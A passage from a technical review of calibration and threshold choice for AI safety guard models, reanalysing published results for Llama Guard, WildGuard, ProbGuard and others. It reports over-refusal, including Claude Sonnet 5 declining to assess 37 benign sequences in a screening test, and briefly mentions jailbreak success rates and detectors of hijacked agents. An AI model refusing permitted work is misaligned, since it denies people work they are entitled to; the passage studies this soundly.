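Like ECE, CDL can be well above zero on a sample even when the score is calibrated. Bairaktari and colleagues consider a calibrated score spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every score in a sample is different, so a recalibration fitted to that sample can replace each one with the outcome that followed. The CDL computed from the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample is, although the true value is zero. They prove that no measure can both approach zero on samples from calibrated scores and limit the swap regret of every user who acts on the exact score.

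Their measure, SCDL, avoids this by having users round the score. With m levels and n samples, rounding causes an error of about 1/m, and sampling noise in ECE adds about √(m/n). For ECE, the total error is smallest with about n^(1/3) levels, where it is about n^(−1/3). SCDL does better because noise in an observed rate matters only if it moves the rate across a user's threshold. For a calibrated score, this happens mainly at levels near the threshold, so the sampling error is only about m/n. The evaluator can then use about √n levels, and the error falls almost as fast as 1/√n. They prove that no measure with this kind of guarantee can improve on 1/√n.

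In the simulations, which compared four measures, SCDL had the smallest standard deviation in three of four settings. This comparison favors SCDL over cutoff error because SCDL's values tend to be smaller. Relative to their averages, cutoff error varied less than SCDL in one of those three settings.

### Comparing neighbouring scores

Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure that needs no bins. The evaluator sorts the cases by score and multiplies each case's error, Y − p, by the error of the next case:

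rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − pᵢ)(Yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

Neighbours have almost the same score, so their errors are like two independent draws at that score. The product of their errors averages zero if the score is calibrated, and about g² if the true rate differs from the score by g. No error is multiplied by itself, so chance doesn't push the estimate upwards as it does with bins.

The expected value of rankECE never exceeds squared ECE. It can be too low if the true rate swings so quickly that neighbours differ, but for a fixed pattern this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Binned estimates miss swings that are much narrower than the bins.

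They also tested the measure on four models that classify Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. Overall, the measure came closer to the reference value than binned estimates did, although ten bins worked well for two of the models on the Amazon reviews. The reference value was itself a corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

Detecting miscalibration in a gate's scores with rankECE can require a large sample. In the three-group example, squared ECE is only 0.0006. With 1,400 random requests, the standard error of rankECE for a calibrated score would be 0.00056, almost as large, so the miscalibration could easily go unnoticed. With 10,000 requests, the standard error falls to 0.0002.

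The guarantee about decisions is also loose. No monotone recalibration can lower the average threshold loss by more than √(rankECE + 16/n). For 10,000 requests, this limit is about 0.047, three times the homework helper's entire loss per request. Taking the square root also makes the error shrink more slowly.

| Measure | Error for a calibrated score shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
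| CDL | Does not shrink | No amount is enough |
| Binned ECE, with the best number of bins | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| Cutoff calibration error | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| SCDL | n^(−1/2) × log n | Slightly more than 4 times as much |
| Square root of rankECE | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |

### How many labels one gate needs

An operator with a known threshold can ask a narrower question, which needs fewer labels. In the three-group example, the homework helper needs to know whether the true rate among requests with a score of 0.02 is above its threshold of 0.05. If the true rate is 0.12, an estimate from n labels has a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/n). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, and it excludes 0.05 if that distance is less than 0.07:

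n = 1.96² × 0.12 × 0.88/0.07² ≈ 83

These requests make up 6% of traffic, so the operator needs about 83/0.06, or 1,400, random requests.

This number is a minimum because the estimate will fall below 0.12 about half the time, and the interval will then usually include 0.05. Doubling it to about 170 labels, or 2,800 random requests, raises the chance of detecting the fault to more than 80%.

Detecting a smaller gap takes far more data. If the true rate were 0.06, the same formula would give about 2,200 labels, or 36,000 random requests. But the helper would lose only 6 per 10,000 requests by answering instead of refusing, compared with 42 at a rate of 0.12. So it makes sense to decide first how small a loss is worth detecting.

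Random sampling is wasteful here, because about 1,260 of the 1,400 requests would come from the safest group. The classifier scores every request and only the labels are expensive, so the operator can sample more heavily near the thresholds in use. Suppose the operator labels 900 requests with a score of 0.01, 400 with a score of 0.02 and 100 with a score of 0.90. To estimate totals for 10,000 requests, it weights each label in these groups by 10, 1.5 and 4 respectively.

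With the same 1,400 labels, the standard error of the helper's excess loss falls from 21 to 10. The estimate of its total loss is about as precise as before, with a standard error of 30 instead of 31. Taking many more labels from the safest group would make the excess loss harder to estimate, while taking many fewer would make the total loss harder to estimate, because each miss found there would represent many requests. The weights are essential because, without them, 10.5% of requests would seem harmful instead of 5.2%.

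Some useful figures need no labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports its classifiers' refusal rates on production traffic in the first week after deployment. A refusal rate is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the gate wrongly refuses.

### Intervals and bands for the loss curve

A bootstrap interval shows how much an estimated loss could vary by chance. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled requests, with replacement, and recomputes the loss. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If some groups were oversampled, the evaluator redraws within each group and keeps the weights. If a few users sent many of the requests, redrawing users is better than redrawing individual requests, because near-identical requests add little information.

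The bootstrap fails when a group's sample contains no harmful requests, because every resample will also contain none, so the interval will have zero width. If the true rate of harmful requests is r, the chance of n harmless requests in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n. So 300 harmless requests in a row show only that the rate is probably below 1%.

Separate 95% intervals at each threshold usually have less than a 95% chance of all containing the true values. Someone who searches the curve for the worst threshold therefore needs a band that covers all thresholds at once. In each bootstrap repetition, the evaluator can record the largest distance between the new curve and the original, measured in standard errors at each threshold. The 95th percentile of these distances then replaces 1.96 in the formula for the interval. For only ten thresholds chosen in advance,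 a 99.5% interval at each is enough, which extends 2.81 standard errors each way.

To measure excess loss, the evaluator should also fit the recalibration on one half of the labels and compute the loss on the other half, so that overfitting does not make the recalibrated curve look better than it is.

### Correcting for the base rate

Weights can restore the proportions of real traffic if the sample came from that traffic. Many tests instead use benchmarks, in which harmful cases are much more common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that flag AI agents following an attacker's instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

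Real traffic can contain very few relevant examples. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare. The company estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025). At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five.

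A change in the base rate alters the meaning of a score. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm at a given score are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often harmful requests get that score than harmless ones do. If the ratio is the same on the benchmark and in deployment, only the first factor changes. For a calibrated score p on a benchmark with base rate b, and a base rate of π in deployment,

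new odds = p/(1 − p) × [π/(1 − π)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Suppose half the requests in the benchmark are harmful, but only 1% of requests in deployment are. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 on the benchmark. In deployment, the odds are 9 × (1/99) = 0.091, which is a probability of 0.091/1.091, or about 0.083. The homework helper should still refuse such a request, but the chatbot should answer it because its threshold is 0.2.

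An operator can instead leave the scores unchanged and convert the threshold. The helper's threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.84 on the benchmark's scale, and the chatbot's threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.96. If the helper applied 0.05 to the uncorrected scores, it would refuse some requests with only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being harmful.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) combines this correction with weights for the test cases. Each harmful case gets a weight of π/b and each harmless case (1 − π)/(1 − b), here 0.02 and 1.98. The evaluator can then draw the loss curve for deployment from benchmark data.

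The base rate needs a good estimate. If 10 of 1,000 random requests are harmful, a 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 0.4% to 1.6%. The corrected probability for a score of 0.9 could then be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.13, which is too wide a range to determine whether the helper should refuse.

The correction also assumes that harmful requests look the same in both settings, and that harmless requests do too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, where more people are ill but the disease causes the same symptoms. It distinguishes this from a covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but each kind of input keeps its probability of the outcome. Under a covariate shift, a score that was correct for every kind of request would remain correct, and the odds correction would make it wrong.

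The assumption is doubtful for safety benchmarks because they may include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are rarer in ordinary traffic. If harmless requests scored 0.9 only a third as often in deployment as on the benchmark, the corrected probability would be 0.21 instead of 0.083, and the chatbot should refuse. Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar effect. When 2% of sessions contained an attack, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every correct one. Changing the mix of easy and difficult harmless sessions moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117. For another classifier, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the best threshold varied widely from one held-out set of prompts to another.

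Experiments show that the assumption matters. When only the base rate changes, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) finds that estimated weights restore calibration almost as well as the true ones. Estimated weights did less well in *Available Guardrails* (2026), which tested models that answer only when they are confident enough. After the share of questions outside the models' scope changed, precision was 0.935 with the true weights and 0.867 with estimated ones, although the models answered more questions with the estimated weights. In a separate test, the experimenters turned some confident correct answers into errors. New labels still helped when 5% of these answers were changed, but at 10% none of the models could be certified as reliable enough to answer.

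A correction can also go out of date when the operator changes the underlying model, as *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes.

### Errors in the labels

Even a random sample of real traffic gives the wrong loss curve if its labels are wrong. Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of the requests in the three-group example, regardless of score. The measured loss rises from 156 to 332 at t = 0.05 and from 101 to 197 at t = 0.5, mostly because some of the many harmless requests are labeled harmful and count as misses. This kind of error raises the curve at every threshold above 0.01. The helper's excess loss changes much less, from 42 to 51.

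A slightly higher error rate would change the helper's decision. If annotators mislabelled 5% of requests, the safest group would have an apparent rate of 0.059 instead of 0.01, and it would look as if the helper should refuse everything. A gate with a low threshold therefore needs labels with an error rate well below that threshold.

Annotators are more likely to disagree about borderline requests. If those requests tend to have similar scores, labeling errors distort the excess loss mainly at thresholds near those scores and the true rates of harm. The operator can ask more annotators about requests with those scores, and use the share who consider a request harmful as its outcome. The loss formulas still work with fractions, but their meaning changes, because a request that one annotator in 20 considers harmful does not necessarily have a 5% chance of causing harm.

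Differences in policy can have a similar local effect. Suppose 60 of the 72 harmful requests in the middle group count as harmless under a policy that permits security research. The group's true rate becomes 0.02, which matches its score, and the helper's excess loss disappears. At t = 0.5, the total loss falls from 101 to 71, but the best action stays the same. An operator using someone else's labels should therefore relabel a sample under its own policy, especially near its threshold. A wrong base rate, by contrast, affects the whole curve because it changes the weight of every miss and every false refusal.

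Refusals also leave a gap in the data, because nobody sees what would have happened if the model had answered. An operator that learns about harm only from incidents that follow the model's answers has no outcomes for requests above its cutoff. It can find out that it should refuse more, as the helper should in the middle group, but not that it should refuse less. The loss curve is then least reliable above the current cutoff, because the operator doesn't know how many more misses a higher cutoff would cause.

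Refusals can also distort a test. In *BioFirewall* (2026), language models screened 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the benign sequences. Its measured error rates therefore cover only the other 106 sequences, of which 41% were toxin stand-ins.

People who label refused requests can judge whether an answer would break the policy, but not whether it would have caused damage. The weight given to a miss should therefore be an average over all policy-breaking requests, including the many that would lead to no damage. If actual damage is 1,900 times as bad as a false refusal but only one policy-breaking request in 100 would cause it, a miss is 19 times as bad and the threshold is 0.05. If the real figure is one in 1,000, the threshold should be about 0.34. An operator who used the wrong figure would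 read the loss curve at the wrong threshold, although the curve itself would be the same.

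## Reading the published tests of guard models

No published test of a guard model appears to report a loss curve, net benefit or CDL. Most tests report F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 and an ECE, and some add recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Each of these figures is useful to some of a guard's users but misleading to others. An operator can often use the underlying error rates to estimate a loss that the evaluators didn't calculate.

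### Getting a score from a one-word verdict

A guard model is a language model, so its verdict is text. Llama Guard, for example, reads a conversation and writes "safe" or "unsafe". At that step the model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. Liu and colleagues keep only the logits of the two labels and turn them into a risk score:

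p = e^z_unsafe / (e^z_safe + e^z_unsafe)

The score depends only on the difference z_unsafe − z_safe, which equals the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The guard normally outputs "unsafe" when this difference is positive, so its verdict uses a threshold of 0.5. An operator with a different threshold t should refuse when the difference is at least ln(t/(1 − t)), which is −2.94 for the homework helper and −1.39 for the chatbot. If the difference is −2, the score is 0.12 and the guard outputs "safe". The chatbot should then answer, but the helper should refuse. An operator who sees only the verdict can't tell these cases apart.

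*TWGuard* (2026) adapts a guard to a local language setting and describes the guard's written verdict as having a fixed decision threshold. It recovers a score from the probability of the first token to compute the area under the precision-recall curve. The precision, recall and false-positive rate it reports are still for the written verdict at its fixed threshold.

### Early evidence of overconfidence

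In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 public benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, from MD-Judge (0.144 and 0.114 on the scale used earlier). Individual results varied widely. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and 68.1% on the harmful requests in HarmBench. When it judged responses to jailbreak attempts, its ECE ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%, depending on which model wrote the responses.

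The study's F1 scores apply to a threshold of 0.5. The ECE isn't tied to any particular threshold, and errors can cancel out in it. The confidence plots are more informative. They show that on one set of test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. Most scores were therefore below 0.1 or above 0.9, so any threshold between those values would give much the same verdicts. This makes error rates at 0.5 a fair guide for the chatbot, whose threshold is 0.2. They are a worse guide for the homework helper, whose threshold is 0.05, because scores below 0.1 can fall on either side of it.

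On adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt its reliability, but overconfidence alone does not explain the two figures. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21.5 points of the ECE come from underconfidence, where verdicts were right more often than the guard's confidence implied. This underconfidence would not cause any wrong verdicts at a threshold of 0.5.

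Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores with temperature scaling, which divides the log odds by a constant T and pulls scores towards 0.5 if T is above 1. They fitted T on one small benchmark and applied it to the others. This lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, but usually by only one to three percentage points, and it raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%.

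Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The evaluator gives the guard a blank input, here a single space, and then divides each label's probability on a real input by that label's probability on the blank one. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards but raised it for WildGuard from 14.4% to 24.1%.

The reason is probably that the method moves the cutoff. It does so according to how the guard scores a blank, which is a strange basis for choosing how strict the guard should be. WildGuard gave the blank a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995/0.005 = 199, and a cutoff of 0.5 on the new score is equivalent to a cutoff of 0.005 on the old one. WildGuard's ECE then fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests and rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's benchmark, as one would expect of a guard that refuses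 nearly everything. One of the Aegis guards gave the blank only a 29.4% probability of being safe, so the same method raises its cutoff to 0.71.

### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests general-purpose models and dedicated guards on the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. The model chooses between (A) flagging the content and (B) not flagging it. The risk score is the probability of (A) as a share of the combined probability of (A) and (B). The model also states its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10.

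The table gives the results for the six general-purpose models, all open-weight and small by current standards. Hu leaves the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, out of the ranking because it ran at mixed numerical precision.

| Model | False refusals | Misses | ECE | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
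| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 5.9 | 0.038 |

Someone who chose a guard model by ECE alone would pick OLMo, which has the lowest ECE of the ranked models but misses more than half of the harmful items.

Hu also computes ECE for each class. Llama's is 0.030 on harmful items, which Hu describes as near-perfect calibration, and 0.730 on benign ones, which Hu describes as much worse. These figures mostly reflect the error rates. Llama's overall accuracy is 0.536 and its ECE is 0.368, so its average confidence is about 0.90. A model with Llama's error rates and a confidence of 0.90 in every verdict would have an ECE of 0.02 on harmful items, where it is right 92% of the time, and 0.75 on benign ones, where it is right 15%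 of the time.

Even a perfectly calibrated score fails a test that measures calibration separately on harmful and benign items. Suppose 100 items have a score of 0.8 and 80 of them are harmful. All 100 are labeled harmful, which is right for every harmful item and wrong for every benign one. The gap between score and accuracy is therefore 0.2 for the harmful items and 0.8 for the benign ones. Calibration compares a score with the share of harmful items among all the items that received it, so it can't be measured on either group alone.

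Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 in Hu's tests, a better result than in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so the two halves were alike.

Hu's claim that scaling leaves the false-refusal and miss rates unchanged is true at a cutoff of 0.5, because log odds of zero stay at zero, but false at any other fixed threshold. After Llama's log odds are divided by 9, the homework helper's threshold of 0.05 corresponds to log odds of −26.5 on the original scale, or a score of about three in a trillion. The helper would now refuse every item with an original score between that and 0.05, all of which it used to answer. Whether this lowers its loss depends on how often items with those scores are actually harmful, which ECE doesn't measure. The temperatures were also fitted on the assumption that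 half of all items are harmful.

Hu's test of human review also focuses on 0.5, because it sends a reviewer the least confident half of the items, those with scores nearest 0.5. This reduces the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo. The helper would want a reviewer to see the items whose risk is nearest 0.05 instead.

The analysis of deployment costs comes closest to a loss curve. Hu calculates

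R = (1 − π) × false-refusal rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of harmful content and λ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false refusal. Multiplying R by t = 1/(1 + λ) gives the threshold loss per request. Hu finds the cheapest model for 15 combinations of π and λ. OLMo wins five of them, mostly where harm is rare, Qwen2.5-32B wins nine, and Gemma wins the one with the most harm and the costliest misses.

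The comparison leaves out the two options that need no model. Answering everything has an expected loss of πλ, and refusing everything has an expected loss of 1 − π. When 1% of content is harmful and both errors are weighted equally, OLMo's expected loss is 0.99 × 0.098 + 0.01 × 0.541 = 0.102, compared with 0.010 for answering everything. The next table repeats the calculation with both options included.

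| λ | t | π = 1% | π = 5% | π = 10% | π = 25% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Answer all | Answer all | Answer all | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 5 | 0.17 | Answer all | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 10 | 0.09 | Answer all | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Refuse all |

Wherever OLMo or Gemma was the best model, the operator would do better using no model at all. These results are for the models' own verdicts, and an operator who moved the cutoff might get something useful from either. False refusals would also probably be rarer in ordinary traffic than on these benchmarks.

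The verdicts also depend on the wording of the test. When Hu swapped the letters of the two options, OLMo's errors on a benchmark of moral judgments went from 3% false refusals and 80% misses to 73% false refusals and 2% misses. The model apparently tends to choose the same letter whichever option it labels. A loss curve for such a model would apply only to the prompt used in the test, and an operator who edits the prompt would have to draw a new one. Hu has released the verdict and confidence for each item, so anyone can draw these curves without running the models again.

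### Saturated scores

Changing the threshold has almost no effect on a guard whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares one such guard with another called ResponseGuard. The first guard writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores are at 0 or 1. When limited to refusing 1% of harmless cases, it keeps about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard outputs a probability without reasoning, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling.

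Recall can collapse at a low false-positive rate when many harmful and harmless requests have the same score. Suppose a guard gives a score of 1 to 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and 0 to the rest. To bring the false-positive rate down to 1%, the operator must let through nine tenths of the harmless requests that scored 1. Since these requests are tied with the harmful ones that scored 1, the operator can only choose at random, so nine tenths of those harmful requests also get through and recall falls from 90% to 9%.

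Such a guard can still suit many users. If 5% of requests are harmful, the fraction that is harmful is 0.32 among requests that score 1 and 0.006 among those that score 0. Following the guard's verdicts is therefore the best use of its score at any threshold between 0.006 and 0.32, a range that includes the thresholds of both the homework helper and the chatbot. A finer score might serve these users better, and a loss curve would show by how much.

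The comparison is limited because the paper gives no recall at a 1% false-positive rate for ResponseGuard, and the two guards differ in their underlying models and training as well as in whether they reason. ResponseGuard's ECE also applies only to a single check of an answer. When it checks a streaming answer after every sentence, with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupts 95.0% of harmful answers but also 28.5% of benign ones. Repeated checks give a benign answer more chances to exceed the threshold. Ten independent checks, each with a 3.3% chance of a false refusal, would produce the same 28.5% rate, so an operator should calibrate the streaming gate as a whole.

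Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) had already run a better-controlled experiment at Apple, reported in *Reasoning's Razor*. They tested the same kinds of model with reasoning switched on and off, and in both cases took the score from the probabilities of the two labels. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but for a version of Llama-3-8B trained as a safety classifier, it lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

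In one example, the estimated probability that a safe input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The scores of false positives also rose towards 100% on average, reaching the same level as those of truly harmful inputs.

As explained earlier, a 1% limit on false positives implies a weighting of false positives against missed harmful requests that may differ from the operator's. Operators can check this using the published rates. The table shows the threshold loss per 10,000 requests if 5% are harmful, using the average rates over nine safety datasets.

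| Guard and cutoff | False-positive rate | Recall | Loss at t = 0.05 | Loss at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, strictest limit | 1% | 13.8% | 414 | 364 |
| Reasoning | 3% | 32.2% | 336 | 328 |
| Reasoning | 5% | 46.0% | 280 | 311 |
| Reasoning, its own verdict | 15.3% | 76.9% | 182 | 383 |
| No reasoning, strictest limit | 1% | 40.0% | 290 | 259 |
| Answer everything | 0% | 0% | 475 | 400 |

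The guard without reasoning is a better choice for the chatbot than the reasoning guard at any of the listed settings. The homework helper does best with the reasoning guard's own verdict, and a 1% limit on false positives would more than double its loss. The title's warning about "critical operating points" is therefore right for the chatbot, but choosing a guard for the helper would require knowing the recall of the guard without reasoning at higher false-positive rates.

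These losses are approximate. The evaluators used the labels to set a separate cutoff for each false-positive rate on each dataset, whereas a deployed gate has one cutoff for all its traffic. The averages also include some total failures. On HarmBench, the reasoning guard's recall was zero at a 1% false-positive rate and only 0.4% at 5%.

Reasoning sometimes helps in the study's hallucination detection tests, where the model judges whether a source supports an answer. On questions about Covid, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6% at the 1% limit. The model's own verdicts on these questions had a false-positive rate of only 2.4%, so there were few confident errors to lower its recall. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning gave a recall of 79.2%.

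Asking the model to state its confidence in words also produces tied scores. At a 1% false-positive rate, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave an average recall on the safety datasets of 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, while its token probabilities gave 16.8% and 30.6%. On several datasets, the recall from stated confidence was zero. Hu's results seem to favor stated confidence, which had the lower ECE for all six models (0.040 against 0.127 for OLMo). Both results can hold because a ten-point scale may match accuracy well on average but be too coarse to separate a risk of 0.02 from one of 0.08, as the homework helper needs to do.

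### Good calibration with a cutoff chosen by F1

Some newer guards are designed to produce better probabilities. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the first few tokens of a model's answer to estimate the risk that the full answer will be unsafe. For each training target, the model completes the same beginning 16 times, and a second model judges each result. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the target is 0.25. ProbGuard learns to predict this share from the model's probabilities for its early tokens.

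The guard's average Brier score is 79.6% lower than that of the best alternative, and its ECE is 71.9% lower. For one model and dataset, the Brier score is 0.014 and the ECE is 0.025. This Brier score measures the squared distance from the estimated share, not from the outcome of a single answer. Perfect predictions of that share would score zero, while an ordinary Brier score would still include the uncertainty about each answer, so the figure can't be compared with Brier scores for other guards.

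The targets have two weaknesses at low thresholds. With 16 samples, the smallest target above zero is 1/16, or 0.0625, so a single unsafe sample puts the target above the homework helper's threshold. The judge also mislabels 5.8% of safe responses as unsafe on one dataset. If those mistakes are spread evenly, a beginning that never leads to harm has an average target of 0.058, and a guard that matched its targets perfectly would make the helper refuse it. Neither problem matters much at a threshold of 0.5.

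Huang and colleagues train a probability, then choose the gate's cutoff by maximising F1 on validation data. This also implies a relative weight for misses and false refusals. F1 equals 2 × TP divided by the number of harmful cases plus the number of refusals, where TP is the number of harmful cases refused. Refusing one more case with risk r adds 2r to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if r is more than half of the current F1. The best cutoff on a calibrated score is therefore half of the highest F1 the guard can reach. At an F1 of 0.9, the cutoff is 0.45, which suits a user who considers a miss 1.2 times as bad as a false refusal. A worse guard gets a lower cutoff, even if its user weighs the two errors the same way.

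In tests with six kinds of jailbreak, ProbGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 54% to 0.8% on one set of harmful prompts and from 38% to 0.7% on another. These rates measure only misses, and a gate that refused everything would reduce them to zero, so readers also need ProbGuard's false-refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two other rules. One chooses the cutoff that maximises the Youden index, which is recall plus the share of harmless cases answered, minus 1. This gives the two error rates equal weight, so it minimises t(1 − π) × false-refusal rate + (1 − t)π × miss rate only when t = π. In traffic where 1% of requests are harmful, the rule suits a user who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false refusal. The other rule sets the cutoff at the lowest score of any known harmful case, so that the gate misses none of them. That test had 100 harmful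 cases, so a new one from the same source would still have about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below the cutoff.

### Three averages for thirteen guards

The most complete calibration table comes from *Safety Reconstructed*, which introduces LLaDA-Guard. This guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them given the label "unsafe" and given the label "safe", rather than predicting a label from the text. It uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods as the log odds of harm. With the same model weights, reading the score from a verdict token instead lowers the average F1 on five datasets from 0.860 to 0.792, so the method of reading a score can matter as much as the model.

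The table gives averages over seven datasets for LLaDA-Guard and six of the 12 other guards.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.353 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.502 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.687 |
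| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.483 |

LLaDA-Guard is best on all three measures, so it is a good candidate for a supplier whose users have many different thresholds. It may not be the best choice for a particular threshold, since another model could have a lower loss there despite these averages.

Llama Guard 4's log loss is much higher than 0.693 (ln 2), which is what an uninformative score of 0.5 for every case would get. Because log loss averages over thresholds, some users on this mix of datasets would lose less by ignoring the scores and refusing everything (if their threshold is 0.5 or lower) or answering everything (if it is higher). The guard's Brier score is only half of the 0.25 that a constant 0.5 would get, so the excess loss must be concentrated at thresholds near 0 and 1, where log loss has most of its weight. Anyone running a strict filter should test this guard's scores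 near their own threshold before relying on them.

The same paper shows how a poor F1 can come from the threshold alone. On responses from the SafeRLHF dataset, ShieldGemma 2B has an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.909 but an F1 of 0.262 at a threshold of 0.5. It ranks harmful responses well but gives most of them scores below 0.5, so it might be quite useful at a lower threshold.

LLaDA-Guard calculates its score as if harmful and harmless texts were equally common. It keeps the cutoff at 0.5 because the base rate in deployment is often unknown. If the scores are right under that assumption and 1% of real traffic is harmful, a score of 0.5 means a risk of 0.01. The default cutoff would then be five times as strict as the homework helper needs.

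An average ECE can hide large differences between datasets. LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranges from 0.019 on one dataset to 0.160 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where Llama Guard 3's is 0.071. An operator whose traffic resembles that benchmark would have reason to prefer Llama Guard 3, even though it ranks second on average.

### Estimating the loss from published error rates

Any study that gives a false-refusal rate and a miss rate at one cutoff also gives a straight line on the loss plot:

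loss per request = t(1 − π) × false-refusal rate + (1 − t)π × miss rate

This is the loss for users who accept the guard's own verdict. Choosing the best cutoff on the same data gives an equal or lower loss, so the line is an upper limit on the lowest loss a user can get with the guard.

Hu's results for four dedicated guards show how much this can add. The losses are per 10,000 requests, of which 5% are harmful.

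| Guard | False refusals | Misses | ECE | Loss at t = 0.05 | Loss at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 186.7 | 229.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 114.0 | 292.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 256.5 | 273.0 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 168.2 | 422.1 |
| Answer everything | 0% | 100% | – | 475.0 | 400.0 |

WildGuard is the better choice for the homework helper, and Llama Guard 3 is the better choice for the chatbot. The lines for the two models cross at a threshold of 0.13. Aegis has the lowest ECE, yet at a threshold of 0.2, following its verdicts is worse than having no guard. If only 1% of requests are harmful, the chatbot would lose less by answering everything than by following any of the four models. WildGuard and Aegis may also look better here than they should, because their training data overlap with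 the benchmarks named after them.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) varied three cutoffs in steps of 0.01, two for the score of the request and one for a review of the answer. The best combination reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 40 to 27 out of 720, while refusals of benign prompts stayed at 10 out of 250. With fewer misses and the same number of false refusals, the new settings have a lower loss at every threshold below 1, so this comparison doesn't depend on how much worse a miss is than a false refusal. The evaluators selected and tested these cutoffs on the same data, so some of the gain may be luck. They ran only a preliminary check with separate data, choosing the cutoffs on 60% of the cases and testing them on the rest.

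Calculating the excess loss requires the true rate of harm among cases with similar scores, which neither error rates at one cutoff nor an average ECE provides. Evaluators who already have scores and labels for each case could calculate the excess loss in minutes. They could also replace the Brier score with the bounded average that Flores and colleagues propose, for example over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20.

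## Testing models that decline uncertain answers

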